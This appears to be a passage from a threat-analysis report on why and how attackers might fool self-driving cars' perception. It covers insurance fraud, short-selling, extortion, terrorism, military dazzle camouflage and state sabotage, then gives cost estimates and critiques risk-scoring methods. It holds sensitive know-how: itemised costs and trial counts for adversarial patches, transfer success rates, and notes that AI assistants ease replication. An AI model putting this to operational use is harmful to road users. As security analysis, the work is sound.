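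A rival can also attack openly. Dan O'Dowd, whose company Green Hills Software sells software to carmakers, paid for a Super Bowl advertisement in 2023 that showed a Tesla hitting a child-sized dummy. He reached a national audience without breaking into anything or putting a patch on a road, though Tesla's supporters pointed out his commercial interest.

### Betting on a fall in the share price

On April 11, 2017, three bombs exploded beside the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, a publicly traded German football club, injuring a player and a police officer. The bomber wanted to profit from a fall in the club's share price and had bought 15,000 put options on its shares. Letters at the scene falsely suggested an Islamist attack.

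A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose a share trades at $50, and an option to sell it at $45 costs $1. If the share falls to $30, the option is worth $15. If it stays above $45, the option expires worthless. Someone who spends $10,000 on 10,000 of these options would receive $150,000 after such a fall, and someone who spends $100,000 could receive $1.5 million. An insurance fraudster can't increase his payout this way, because his claim has to match his supposed injuries.

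The bombing is a precedent for the motive, but the plan went badly. The shares dipped and soon recovered. The bomber had bought options on the day of the attack, using the internet connection at the hotel where he and the team were staying, and the trades helped police find him. They arrested him ten days later, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

A robotaxi operator might be easier to ruin than a football club. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and the company soon halted its driverless cars everywhere. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion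 on it.

The accident was only part of the reason Cruise was removed from the roads, although the headline of Mollman (2024), *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi*, attributes the removal to it. California's regulator said Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging, and Cruise later admitted to filing a false report. Even an attacker who could cause a crash couldn't make the company hide it.

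Even someone who had foreseen all of this would probably have lost money. Cruise had no publicly traded shares, so they would have had to bet against its parent company, General Motors, whose shares rose from about $29 in late October 2023 to over $50 a year later. Betting against Waymo would similarly mean betting against its owner, Alphabet. If Waymo made up 4% of Alphabet's value and lost half its worth overnight, Alphabet's shares should fall by about 2%, which they sometimes do for no obvious reason. Companies that do little besides self-driving, such as Aurora, Pony AI and WeRide, are more exposed. But fewer people trade options on small companies, so a large order is easier to notice.

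The bet depends on several events happening in turn. Suppose the attack has a 10% chance of causing a serious crash, the crash has a 30% chance of leading to a suspension, and the suspension has a 50% chance of pushing the shares down to $30 before the options expire. The chance of all three is 1.5%, and the expected payout on the $10,000 bet is $2,250. The crash also has to look like a software failure, because investors who learned of a patch on the road would have less reason to sell.

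Cruise's collapse weakens the argument that a company wouldn't sabotage a rival because a disaster at one would bring down the others. Waymo, Cruise's main competitor in San Francisco, kept its permits and went on growing.

Someone who could fool a listed company's cars could profit legally by betting against its shares and then publishing a video of the attack from a test track. Something similar happened in 2016, when the security firm MedSec told Muddy Waters, an investment firm, about flaws it had found in St. Jude Medical's heart devices. Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude's shares and then published the findings, and the shares fell by about 5% that day. Nobody had to attack a patient, but the plan carried some risk, because St. Jude sued.

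### Extortion

An extortionist would threaten to make an operator's cars stop or crash unless the operator paid. One successful attack might be enough to make the threat credible, and the operator has plenty of money. Dodds reports that in the ramming lawsuit, Waymo's lawyers wrote that the company was "particularly sensitive to reputational critiques relating to safety".

The cost of the disruption limits what an extortionist can demand. Suppose the threat would keep 300 cars off the road for a week, and each car earns $400 a day. The operator would lose $840,000. It might pay more to prevent an injury, but it would also have to consider that he could return next month with the same pattern.

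The extortionist also has to prove that the threat is real. An anonymous email proves little by itself, so he has to fool a car, and the car records what fooled it. In Schechter and Smith's model, a flaw is worth more the longer it stays secret, but an extortionist reveals his at the start. The operator's engineers can then train the software on the recorded pattern, or route cars around the place where he used it. Someone who threatens to burn cars doesn't have this problem, because a software update can't protect a car from fire.

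Collecting the money is dangerous as well. A British farmer put shards of metal into jars of baby food in Tesco supermarkets and demanded £1.4 million in bitcoin. Police officers posing as Tesco staff paid him £100,000 during the investigation, and in 2020 a court sentenced him to 14 years. Ransomware gangs often do better, partly because they can work from a country that won't extradite them, whereas someone has to be in Phoenix to put a patch on a road there.

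No case of extortion using a perception attack is publicly known. This is weaker evidence than the lack of staged crashes, because a company that paid would have good reason to keep it secret.

### Gain, collection and traceability

The amounts marked "assumed" come from the invented examples above.

| Route | Gain from one success | How easily the attacker collects | What could identify the attacker |
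|---|---|---|---|
| Staged collision | Often $16,000 to $140,000, occasionally more | Slowly, through medical claims and lawsuits | His name on the claim, the vehicle's recordings |
| Robbery or cargo theft | $300 from a passenger (assumed); perhaps $60,000 from a truckload | At once from a passenger; through a buyer for cargo | Recordings, the truck's location, the buyer |
| Sabotage by a rival | $1.3 million to $50 million (assumed) | Without effort, but slowly and perhaps shared with other rivals | Employees, messages, the patch |
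| Bet on the share price | 15 times the stake (assumed) | Very easily, if the shares fall in time | A brokerage account in his name |
| Extortion | Up to about $840,000 (assumed) | With difficulty, since the operator may refuse or call the police | The demand, the demonstration, the payment |

Short sellers and rival companies stand to gain the most money, but their gains depend on how the public, regulators and investors react to a crash. Robbery doesn't depend on those reactions, but it seldom requires a perception attack, because a robber close enough to fool the vehicle can usually just block it.

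Of the five, the insurance fraudster is the most likely to use a pattern. Insurers already pay for staged crashes, experienced rings exist, and the usual method may fail against robotaxis that brake in time. The best target would be a vehicle that relies on cameras alone and whose owner is less likely than Waymo to investigate the crash. If fraudsters do start using patterns, insurers should begin to see rear-end collisions in which the self-driving car never braked and several passengers in the car in front all report neck pain.

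## Terrorists and militaries

Terrorists and governments would mostly attack perception for reasons other than money. Terrorists want to kill people and spread fear, and armies want to keep their own vehicles and destroy the enemy's.

### Driverless car bombs and fooled cars

A terrorist could load his own driverless vehicle with explosives or send it into a crowd, without needing a suicide driver. He could also fool somebody else's vehicle into crashing. Threat assessments often group these attacks together, even though a driverless car bomb needs working perception to reach its target and fooling another vehicle requires its perception to fail.

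A workshop at University College London shows how easily the two run together. In February 2019 the university's Dawes Centre for Future Crime brought together 31 people to rank crimes that AI might make possible. Fourteen came from universities, seven from companies and ten from the public sector, including the police, the Home Office and the National Crime Agency. Over two days they worked in small groups and rated each crime on four scales:

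- Harm: the damage to victims or to society, including terror.
- Criminal profit: how far the crime achieves the criminal's aim, which may be money but may also be terror or a ruined reputation.
- Achievability: how feasible the crime is, given the technology and skill it takes.
- Defeatability: how hard the crime is to prevent, detect or make unprofitable. Despite the name, a high score means that it is difficult to stop.

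Each group sorted the crimes onto a grid with few places at either end, so the ratings show how a crime compared with the others on the list, not how likely anyone thought it was. For the overall score, the organizers added achievability to defeatability, added harm to profit, and took the smaller sum. A devastating crime that hardly anyone could carry out would therefore rank low.

Delegates rated six of the 18 crimes as high concerns. One was the use of driverless vehicles as weapons. They thought this highly achievable and harmful, but fairly easy to stop, because barriers that stop vehicles with drivers would also stop driverless ones. Another, the disruption of AI-controlled systems, scored high on harm, profit and difficulty of stopping, but lower on achievability, because an attacker usually needs detailed knowledge of the system or access to it. Greatrix's *AI enabled future crime*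 gives power failures, traffic gridlock and a breakdown of food logistics as examples of such disruption.

A patch that fools a robotaxi is a small part of the category of disrupting AI-controlled systems, which also covers power grids and food supplies. The organizers mentioned adversarial attacks as a reason to think that AI systems may be inherently vulnerable, but the delegates did not rate attacks on vehicle perception separately. The workshop's high ranking of driverless vehicles was a judgment about car bombs and ramming, so it is not evidence about stickers on stop signs.

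*Algorithms and Terrorism*, a 2021 report by UNICRI and UNCCT, two United Nations bodies that work on crime and terrorism, groups two threats in one sentence: autonomous car bombs, and self-driving cars that cause serious accidents or block roads. Its examples of terrorist interest all concern cars used as weapons. In 2016 a video apparently made by the Islamic State (ISIL) showed a remote-controlled car with mannequins inside to make it look occupied. In 2018 British prosecutors said two ISIL supporters had planned to use a driverless car in an attack. UNICRI and UNCCT found no clear evidence that any terrorist organization had yet used AI directly, and they thought a self-driving car's collision avoidance would thwart many plots.

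To drive a self-driving car into a crowd, a terrorist would first have to defeat the software that brakes for pedestrians, which is a reason to attack the car's perception. A remote-controlled car like ISIL's avoids this problem.

The UN report is older than some coverage suggests. *UN says terrorist use of AI is 'very likely'* (Koithara, 2025) dates it to May 2025. Terrorists have used AI since the report came out, though for familiar purposes. Prosecutors said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in May 2025 had used an AI chat program to look up explosives.

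Europol, the European Union's police agency, published a newer assessment of unmanned systems in December 2025, which Riehle (2026) summarizes in *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*. According to Futurism's *Crimes of the Future*, Europol expects that police may have to work out whether a driverless car crashed because of a cyberattack or a malfunction. That is a reason to train investigators, but it isn't evidence that anyone is planning such an attack.

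### Why terrorists would probably choose something else

A perception attack is a poor way to kill people. Suppose a patch hides a stop sign from one in ten passing robotaxis, one in ten of those that run the sign hits something, and one in fifty collisions kills someone. A terrorist could then expect one death for every 5,000 robotaxis that pass. By that point 500 would have run the sign and 50 would have crashed, and the operator would have sent someone to inspect the sign long before. These figures are invented, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the patch to be as effective as a bomb.

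Ordinary attacks are also cheap. The London bombings of July 2005 killed 52 people and cost less than £8,000, according to the official British account. In Nice in 2016, one man with a rented truck killed 86 people. In the earlier invented example, crafting a patch and placing it twenty times costs $6,000, so a terrorist who chose that method would save little or nothing and would probably kill nobody.

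Research on weapon choice supports the same conclusion. Koehler-Derrick and Milton (2019), in *Choose Your Weapon*, start from historians' observation that modern terrorists rely almost exclusively on guns and bombs. They argue that a group's goals and size explain how it divides its attacks between the two. Jackson and Frelinger (2007), in *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal*, found from a random sample of recorded incidents that groups do differ in how they use technology. But one common explanation for the overall reliance on guns and bombs is that terrorists want their operations to succeed and so distrust complicated methods. A group can test a bomb in a field, but to test a patch properly it would need the same vehicle and software as its target, or would have to experiment on public roads, where the cars record everything.

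This research shows that terrorists have passed over many complicated weapons. Most of the attacks it covers happened before robotaxis existed, so it can't settle whether terrorists would attack self-driving perception.

Another difficulty is that a terrorist, unlike someone betting against the operator's shares, needs people to know that the crash was an attack. A bombing is obviously an attack, but the public would probably blame a robotaxi crash on a malfunction, and a group that claimed responsibility might look as if it were taking credit for an accident. The group could prove its claim by publishing the pattern, but then, like an extortionist, it probably couldn't use the pattern again.

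### Would the novelty be worth it?

But terrorists may care about more than the number of deaths. A crash that killed two passengers in a driverless car might frighten more people than a shooting that killed two, because passengers have to trust a machine they can't control or inspect. The Cruise accident injured one person and helped end the company's driverless service. If a group could produce that kind of reaction on purpose, its gain from a single success might be large even if p were low.

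Some evidence suggests that certain groups prefer spectacular methods. *Do the Means Match the Ends* compares 69,540 attacks by 600 terrorist organizations. Groups with maximalist goals were significantly more likely than those with limited goals to attack governments and to use what the study calls sensational weaponry. Their attacks also killed more people, which the study attributes to those weapons. This is consistent with groups wanting both spectacle and deaths, and a patch is unlikely to cause the deaths.

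Experts had a similar argument after March 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies recounts that many experts thought this "qualitative leap" would soon inspire other groups, while others disagreed. Those who disagreed have been right so far. In the three decades since, no other terrorist group has carried out a comparable nerve-agent attack, despite the worldwide attention Aum's received.

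Drones are a better example of terrorists adopting new technology. ISIL has used them since about 2016, and in what may have been its first drone attack it killed two Kurdish fighters and wounded two French soldiers in northern Iraq. UNCCT and UNICRI say drones appeal to terrorists because they are affordable, convenient, available to anyone and hard to counter, and because their effect is dramatic. But a patch that works on a robotaxi, unlike a ready-to-fly drone, is not for sale and cannot carry a bomb.

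The argument from novelty is most convincing for an attacker who opposes automation itself. He would care less about the number of dead than about whether people stopped trusting driverless cars. A crash caused by a few stickers might serve him better than burning a robotaxi, because a fire doesn't show that the car's driving is unreliable. There is no publicly documented case of such an attacker, or any terrorist group, attacking a vehicle's perception. If that changes, the early signs would probably be patterns and test videos in extremist forums.

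### What changes for a military

An army has a much stronger reason to fool machine vision, because an enemy may use it to find and destroy the army's vehicles. The army's gain is the value of a truck or bomber that survives, along with its crew and cargo.

Suppose a truck is worth $100,000 and a striped paint job costs $200. The paint is worth it if it lowers the chance of losing the truck by 0.2 percentage points. If the army also spends $5 million designing and testing the pattern and paints 5,000 trucks, that adds $1,000 per truck, and the paint has to lower the risk by 1.2 points, which is still a small reduction near a front line. For a bomber worth $100 million, $5,000 of protection pays for itself if it prevents one loss per 20,000 bombers. No vandal or insurance fraudster could justify spending $5 million on a pattern, but an army spends that much on a single tank.

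An army also has an easier job. It owns the vehicles, so it can cover every surface, including the wheels, without disguising the pattern as dirt or graffiti. It usually only needs to keep a machine from recognizing a truck, not make the machine detect something specific.

The expected legal penalty also nearly disappears, because the laws of war expressly permit camouflage and decoys. A soldier who paints his truck to fool a drone commits no crime, but he risks the paint failing or making him easier to find.

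An army could also try to crash an enemy's self-driving supply truck by fooling its perception. But a soldier close enough to put a pattern in front of the truck could usually mine the road or shoot at the truck instead, so almost all documented cases involve hiding rather than causing crashes.

### Tires, stripes and painted bombers

By August 2023, Russia had begun covering bombers with car tires at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine that Ukrainian drones had attacked repeatedly. An early report, The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, suggested the tires might confuse cruise missiles that find their target by comparing sensor images with stored ones, but said nobody knew whether this worked.

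A year later, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) said that the US military had confirmed the explanation. It quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, who said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognizing a plane with tires on its wings. This is good evidence that tires can fool a model, but weaker evidence of what Russia intended, and it doesn't show that a missile ever missed because of them. According to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*, Russia has not explained the tires, and they did not help during Operation Spider's Web, the Ukrainian drone attack on several air bases in June 2025. SlashGear attributes this to the way Ukraine carried out the attack, so the failure doesn't show how tires would do against an image-matching missile.

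Russia has also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2 and the outline of a submarine at a naval base. According to The War Zone, these decoys are most likely meant to draw missiles with imaging seekers away from real targets. Nobody has reported a missile hitting one. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, doubted in 2024 that simple decoys would fool an advanced opponent, who would also look at an aircraft's daily activity and the signals it emits.

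Since late May 2026, photographs have shown Russian military trucks painted with vivid white stripes or leaf-like swirls. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) compares them with the "dazzle" paint that British warships wore in the First World War to make their course and speed hard to judge. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (Modern Ghana, 2026) reports that a Russian military blogger described the stripes as an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones. It also quotes a drone expert who thinks the aim is "almost certainly" to complicate targeting.

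Todd Humphreys, who works on navigation at the University of Texas at Austin, says the stripes might keep a model from recognizing a truck because it learns what trucks look like from training images, which are unlikely to include striped ones (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine*, 2026). The stripes are cruder than the patches in academic papers, and the Russians painting them may not know anything about the model they are trying to fool.

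How much the stripes help is unknown, and there are reasons for doubt. People still fly most of the drones, and a striped truck is easier for a person to spot than a dark green one. Newdick notes that infrared cameras may not be affected. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says the effect depends largely on how a drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras. Ukraine could also train its drones to look for stripes, since only Russian trucks have them.

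In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Humphreys says he expects any particular paint job to work only briefly, because engineers can retrain the model on thousands of images of painted vehicles. Moore worried that if retraining takes six months and the enemy puts something new on the wings the next day, the engineers will have done a great deal of work for very little. Whether paint remains useful therefore depends on whether one side can repaint faster than the other can retrain.

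It matters less to an army than to an extortionist if a trick soon stops working. Suppose a truck has a 5% risk of being destroyed each month, and the stripes halve that risk for only one month. The $200 of paint then saves the army $2,500 on average.

The clearest confirmed case of people fooling a ground robot comes from a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to a DARPA official, engineers spent six days training a robot to detect Marines, then challenged eight of them to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded, and none needed a computed pattern. Two somersaulted toward the robot, two crept up under a cardboard box, and another disguised himself as a fir tree. But the robot was an early system in a friendly test, and a person watching its camera feed would have noticed a moving box.

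These cases are only loosely relevant to robotaxis. They show that vision models can fail badly on things they have not seen before, which is also a problem on civilian roads. But a drone that doesn't recognize a striped truck may fly on, whereas a robotaxi has to avoid the truck even if it can't identify it. The robotaxi's lidar could also still detect the truck.

### Sabotage of civilian fleets by a state

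A government might want to disrupt another country's robotaxis in a crisis. Hundreds of cars stopping at once could block ambulances and troop movements, and a few crashes could cause alarm.

US officials take sabotage of cars seriously, but they have concentrated on the supply chain. In January 2025 the Department of Commerce published a rule on connected vehicles, which exchange data with outside networks. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), bans the import and sale of certain vehicle hardware and software from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. It is based on an executive order that lets the department prohibit transactions that pose an undue risk of sabotage, of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure, or of other unacceptable harm to national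 security.

The bureau argues that China and Russia can legally compel companies to cooperate with their security services, and that those companies may have privileged access to the vehicles that contain their products, so the two governments could use them to collect data from American cars or manipulate the cars remotely. As evidence of intent, the bureau says China has already placed malware on US critical infrastructure networks. This supports the claim that China prepares for sabotage in advance, but it doesn't involve cars. The rule's case about vehicles rests on what suppliers could do rather than on an attack that has happened.

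The bureau first considered six vehicle systems, including driver assistance and battery management, but settled on two after companies asked for a narrower rule. The rule covers hardware and software for the systems that connect a vehicle to the outside world, but only software for automated driving systems, so it doesn't ban a Chinese lidar sensor merely because a self-driving car uses it. The rule also exempts vehicles over 10,000 pounds, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Publishes Final Rule Prohibiting the Sale and Importation of Connected Vehicles* (2025). That includes large driverless trucks, although the bureau said it would write a separate rule for commercial vehicles.

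A rule about suppliers can't stop anyone from sticking a patch on a road sign. But the bureau's priorities make sense, because a state that wanted to disrupt a fleet would have good reason to attack its software instead.

The main reason is that software access could reach a whole fleet, while patches need people to put them up. Suppose a state wants to stop 1,000 robotaxis in one night, and each patch meets one car and works one time in ten. The state needs 10,000 placements. At $50 each, they cost $500,000, which is trivial for a government. But if one agent can manage 20 in a night, the state also needs 500 agents in the city. Even if each patch meets five cars, it needs 100 agents, and the police could learn about the plan by catching one of them.

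A state can leave malware in place for years and activate it on the day a war starts, whereas rain, road crews or a software update may defeat an adversarial patch within weeks. Access to the software can also give the state data about where people go, which is useful even without sabotage.

A state reveals its software access by using it. Once the cars stop, investigators will look for the cause, and the state may lose both a means of sabotage and a source of intelligence. It would probably save such access for a serious conflict and use something more expendable for peacetime harassment.

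A roadside attack might make more sense against one person. Such an attack is hard to attribute, which puts terrorists off but could appeal to an intelligence service that wanted a dissident's death to look like a malfunction. But the service would have to know which car he was in, and most crashes at city speeds aren't fatal. The car's recordings might also reveal the pattern that caused the crash.

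States that have hired people for peacetime sabotage have often chosen arson. Lithuanian prosecutors linked a May 2024 arson attack on an IKEA store in Vilnius to Russian military intelligence. They said the recruits had agreed to attack shopping centers in Lithuania and Latvia for €10,000.

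## What it costs to craft and place an attack

An attacker has a one-time cost, K, to craft the attack and a recurring cost, m, to place it. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) divides an attacker's costs the same way. Its initial costs include gathering intelligence about the victim, stealing the victim's model or training a substitute, hardware, software and skilled labor. An attacker bears some of these costs even if he decides not to attack, because finding out whether an attack is worthwhile takes time. Samsinger and colleagues had attacks on digital images in mind, so they didn't count the cost of a car to test on or of someone to put up a poster.

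### The bill, item by item

Carmakers keep their models secret, and Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, know of no general way to reverse-engineer them. An attacker without inside help therefore designs a pattern on a free public model and hopes it also fools the carmaker's. This black-box attack saves money but is less likely to succeed than a white-box attack, which an insider who knows the model can mount.

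The computing needed for an attack is cheap. Ma, Wang and colleagues (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, 2025) used a single Nvidia A100, a data-center processor, to design posters that cars mistake for road signs. Sun and colleagues ran the live part of their diversion attack on a workstation with one RTX 3090, a gaming card that launched at $1,499 in 2020. If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, 100 hours cost $200.

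The price of test equipment depends on the target. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four ordinary cars from popular brands, and renting one might cost $80 a day. Waymo doesn't rent out its robotaxis for private experiments, so an attacker who wanted a realistic test on one would have to practice on public roads.

Researchers often save money by using miniature cars. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that a camouflage pattern covering a 1:18-scale model car succeeded about 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the type of vision model. Sun and colleagues used a Donkey Car, a hobbyist kit that costs a few hundred dollars. Tests on a miniature can show that a pattern still works after printing and in real light, but not what a full-sized vehicle would do.

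Trial runs add labor costs. Ma and colleagues drove each car past a poster ten times per scenario. An attack that works 5% of the time needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At ten minutes a run, two people would need about ten hours, which would cost about $600 at $30 an hour each.

Labor is probably the largest cost. If adapting a published method takes 80 hours at $50 an hour, labor costs $4,000. Adding $200 for computing, $240 for three days' car rental and $600 for trial runs brings K to $5,040, close to the hypothetical $5,000 used earlier. An attacker who had to invent the method would pay far more.

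A poster costs little to make and put up. Ma and colleagues printed one 60 centimeters square, which might cost $10 at a print shop. Twenty minutes of labor to put it up adds $10 at $30 an hour, so m is about $20. A professional vinyl wrap to cover a whole car usually costs a few thousand dollars. With a laser, someone has to operate it for each attack.

The attacker also has to replace posters that other people remove. If a poster lasts two weeks, keeping one up for a year takes 26 placements, or $520. Redesigning the pattern costs more. If the operator retrained its model every month, and the attacker needed a new pattern each time at half the cost of the first, the attacker would spend $2,500 a month on design and about $43 on posters.

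### Published prices

The most specific published price is for lasers. Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, put the equipment for a laser attack at around $10,000 and describe it as hard to carry and visible to everyone on the street. Neither this assessment nor their policy brief, *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?* (2024), breaks down the total.

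An attack on lidar need not cost that much. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to add or remove objects in lidar data, and disrupted Autoware, an open-source driving system. They call the method low-cost but give no price in their summary. The other papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe hardware and materials, so the table combines those descriptions with Chakraborty and Chen's cost ratings.

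| Class of attack | Published cost | Equipment or materials |
|---|---|---|
| Printed image | "Low" | An ordinary printer |
| Patch or poster | "Low" | A 60 cm poster and one data-center processor |
| Camouflage over a whole object | "Low" | Printed film, on a 1:18-scale car |
| 3D object | "High" | 3D printing |
| Screen on a lead car | None given | One workstation; a phone for the small-scale test |
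| Mirrors against lidar | "Low-cost" | Mirror-like surfaces |
| Electromagnetic interference | "Medium" | Specialized equipment |
| Light projection | "High" | A projector |
| Laser | About $10,000 | Laboratory electronics and aiming equipment |

Some of these cost ratings look wrong. Chakraborty and Chen give camouflage the same low cost rating as a printed picture, although a vinyl wrap costs more. They also put projection in the same cost class as lasers, although consumer projectors sell for a few hundred dollars.

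### Have AI tools lowered the expertise needed?

General AI tools have probably lowered the cost of crafting an attack, mainly for people copying a published method. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild three attacks, consulting all three original teams, because none of the teams had released its code. Two of the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the originals, and the third worked better. A coding assistant can now do much of this work, and can explain a paper to someone who has never trained a vision model.

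Image generators also help attackers design the images. Ma and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a free model released in 2022. In their survey of 121 people, 41% thought the resulting images were likely to appear in daily life, compared with 12% to 18% for three earlier attacks. But improving on a ready-made generator took expertise. An earlier method that relied only on text prompts fooled eight detectors 15.3% of the time on average, while Ma and colleagues' method reached 82.7%.

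This evidence is indirect. A better test would ask people with no background in machine learning to reproduce a published attack, give half of them an AI assistant, and compare how long the two groups took. Even if the assistant saved them most of the design work, they would still have to put the poster up, find a car and drive it past.

### The UC Irvine risk scores

Chakraborty and Chen, who work at the University of California, Irvine, tried to estimate how likely attackers are to use each kind of attack in real life. They reviewed 56 papers published from 2017 to 2023 and sorted the attacks into eight types. They then proposed seven metrics:

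- the attacker's knowledge of the system
- effectiveness, usually the published success rate
- robustness to changes in weather and light
- deployability, or how easy the attack is to carry out
- stealthiness
- the attacker's cost
- evaluation level: whether researchers tested a component, a simulation or a whole vehicle.

So far they have scored only deployability, stealthiness and cost. An attack gets 1, 2/3 or 1/3 on each, where 1 is the most attractive to an attacker. The risk score is the product of the three.

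| Attack | Deployability | Stealthiness | Cost | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projection, laser or sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

Chakraborty and Chen say that the values are subjective and that they would need a user study to get real ones. If "medium" were worth 1/2 instead of 2/3, camouflage would score 0.25 and fall below 3D objects in the ranking. The lowest value for cost is 1/3, even for a laser that cost $10 million, so no attack can score less than 1/27 as much as a printed image.

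The multiplication is a more serious problem. To find the probability that an attacker uses an attack given all of its metrics, Chakraborty and Chen multiply the probabilities given each metric separately. They do this on the grounds that the metrics are independent, but independence doesn't justify it. Suppose 10% of attackers use a certain attack, and three independent facts about it have no bearing on their choice. The probability is still 10% given any or all of those facts, but multiplying would give 0.1%. The metrics also overlap, because a bulky laser is both hard to deploy and easy to notice, so the product counts its bulk twice.

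Chakraborty and Chen also leave out effectiveness, which they plan to add later, and motive, which isn't among the seven metrics. A traffic cone shows why motive matters. It is easy to deploy (1), cheap (1) and conspicuous (1/3), so it would score only 0.33, half as much as a patch. Yet the man in Denver has trapped Waymos with cones about 30 times, and there is no publicly documented patch attack on a Waymo. Chakraborty and Chen set out to rate attacks that make perception err, and the cones don't do that. But a protester may want people to see what he is doing, while a fraudster needs to hide it, so the same stealthiness score can't be right for both.

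### Rating a sticker and a laser by the industry standard

Carmakers have a more established method in ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. They rate the impact and feasibility of each possible attack and combine the two into a risk value from 1 to 5. United Nations rules require a cybersecurity risk assessment before a new type of vehicle can be approved.

The standard offers three example methods for rating feasibility. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) shows that two of them rate every attack requiring physical access as "very low", however easy it is. It is unclear how this applies to a sticker on a road sign, since the attacker never touches the car. Under the simplest method, an analyst must rate the sticker very low if they class it as a "physical" attack, but medium if they class it as "adjacent".

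The third method adds up points for five kinds of difficulty. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The ratings below use the standard's example point values, but the level chosen for each kind of difficulty is a rough estimate. "First" means an attacker who has to develop the attack, and "copied" means one who already has a working pattern or procedure.

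| Factor | Sticker, first | Sticker, copied | Laser, first | Laser, copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 (up to six months) | 0 (up to a day) | 17 (up to six months) | 4 (up to a month) |
| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 0 (layman) | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 (public) | 0 (public) | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Window of opportunity | 1 (easy) | 1 (easy) | 4 (moderate) | 4 (moderate) |
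| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) | 4 (specialized) | 4 (specialized) |
| Total | 24 | 1 | 31 | 15 |
| Feasibility | Low | High | Very low | Medium |

A sticker attack is more feasible than a laser attack, whether the attacker designs it from scratch or copies it. But copying matters more than the choice of method, since a copied laser attack is easier than a sticker designed from scratch. Breier and Hou similarly write that the first person to attack car electronics may need months, while a follower needs only the published procedure and the same equipment.

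The scale exaggerates some differences. If an expert developed the sticker in one month instead of six, its total would fall from 24 to 11 and its feasibility rating would rise from low to high. Breier and Hou note that the smart-card industry avoids part of this problem by rating the effort of creating an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. ISO/SAE 21434 combines the two, which correspond roughly to K and m.

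Requiring inside knowledge can change a rating just as much. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) applies the method to an attack on a vehicle's internal signals. A version that requires confidential design data and an expert scores 21 points (low feasibility), while one that needs no design data, and therefore less time and skill, scores 8 (high feasibility).

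This helps explain why another survey nearly reverses Chakraborty and Chen's ranking. In *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) used an adapted version of the standard to rate published attacks on cameras. Of the six that used printed images, stickers or 3D objects, they rated four low-risk and two medium. The five physical-world attacks they rated high-risk all used projectors, lasers or other light. They gave white-box attacks 11 points for knowledge, which greatly lowered the risk scores of most of the stickers, while the five light attacks needed no inside knowledge. They also left out time, the factor that makes the biggest difference in the table above.

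Neither ranking shows which attack is more likely. Kühr and colleagues consider the harm an attack can do, but not whether anyone wants to do it. Chakraborty and Chen ignore the attacker's need for inside knowledge, which is a large omission when the target is a commercial vehicle.

### How often attacks work on commercial cars

At the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang and colleagues reported testing whether published attacks could hide signs from cars on the market. They used three attacks, each designed on two public models, and printed them for stop signs and 25 mph signs. They drove the cars past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. Not every car could read both kinds of sign, so they tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and model, three times each.

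The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between models.

Trial runs are worth paying for because they would let an attacker keep the two patterns that worked and discard the rest. His chance of hiding a stop sign might then be close to 100% for that kind of car and close to zero for the other car that reads stop signs, so he shouldn't simply use 6.67% as his p.

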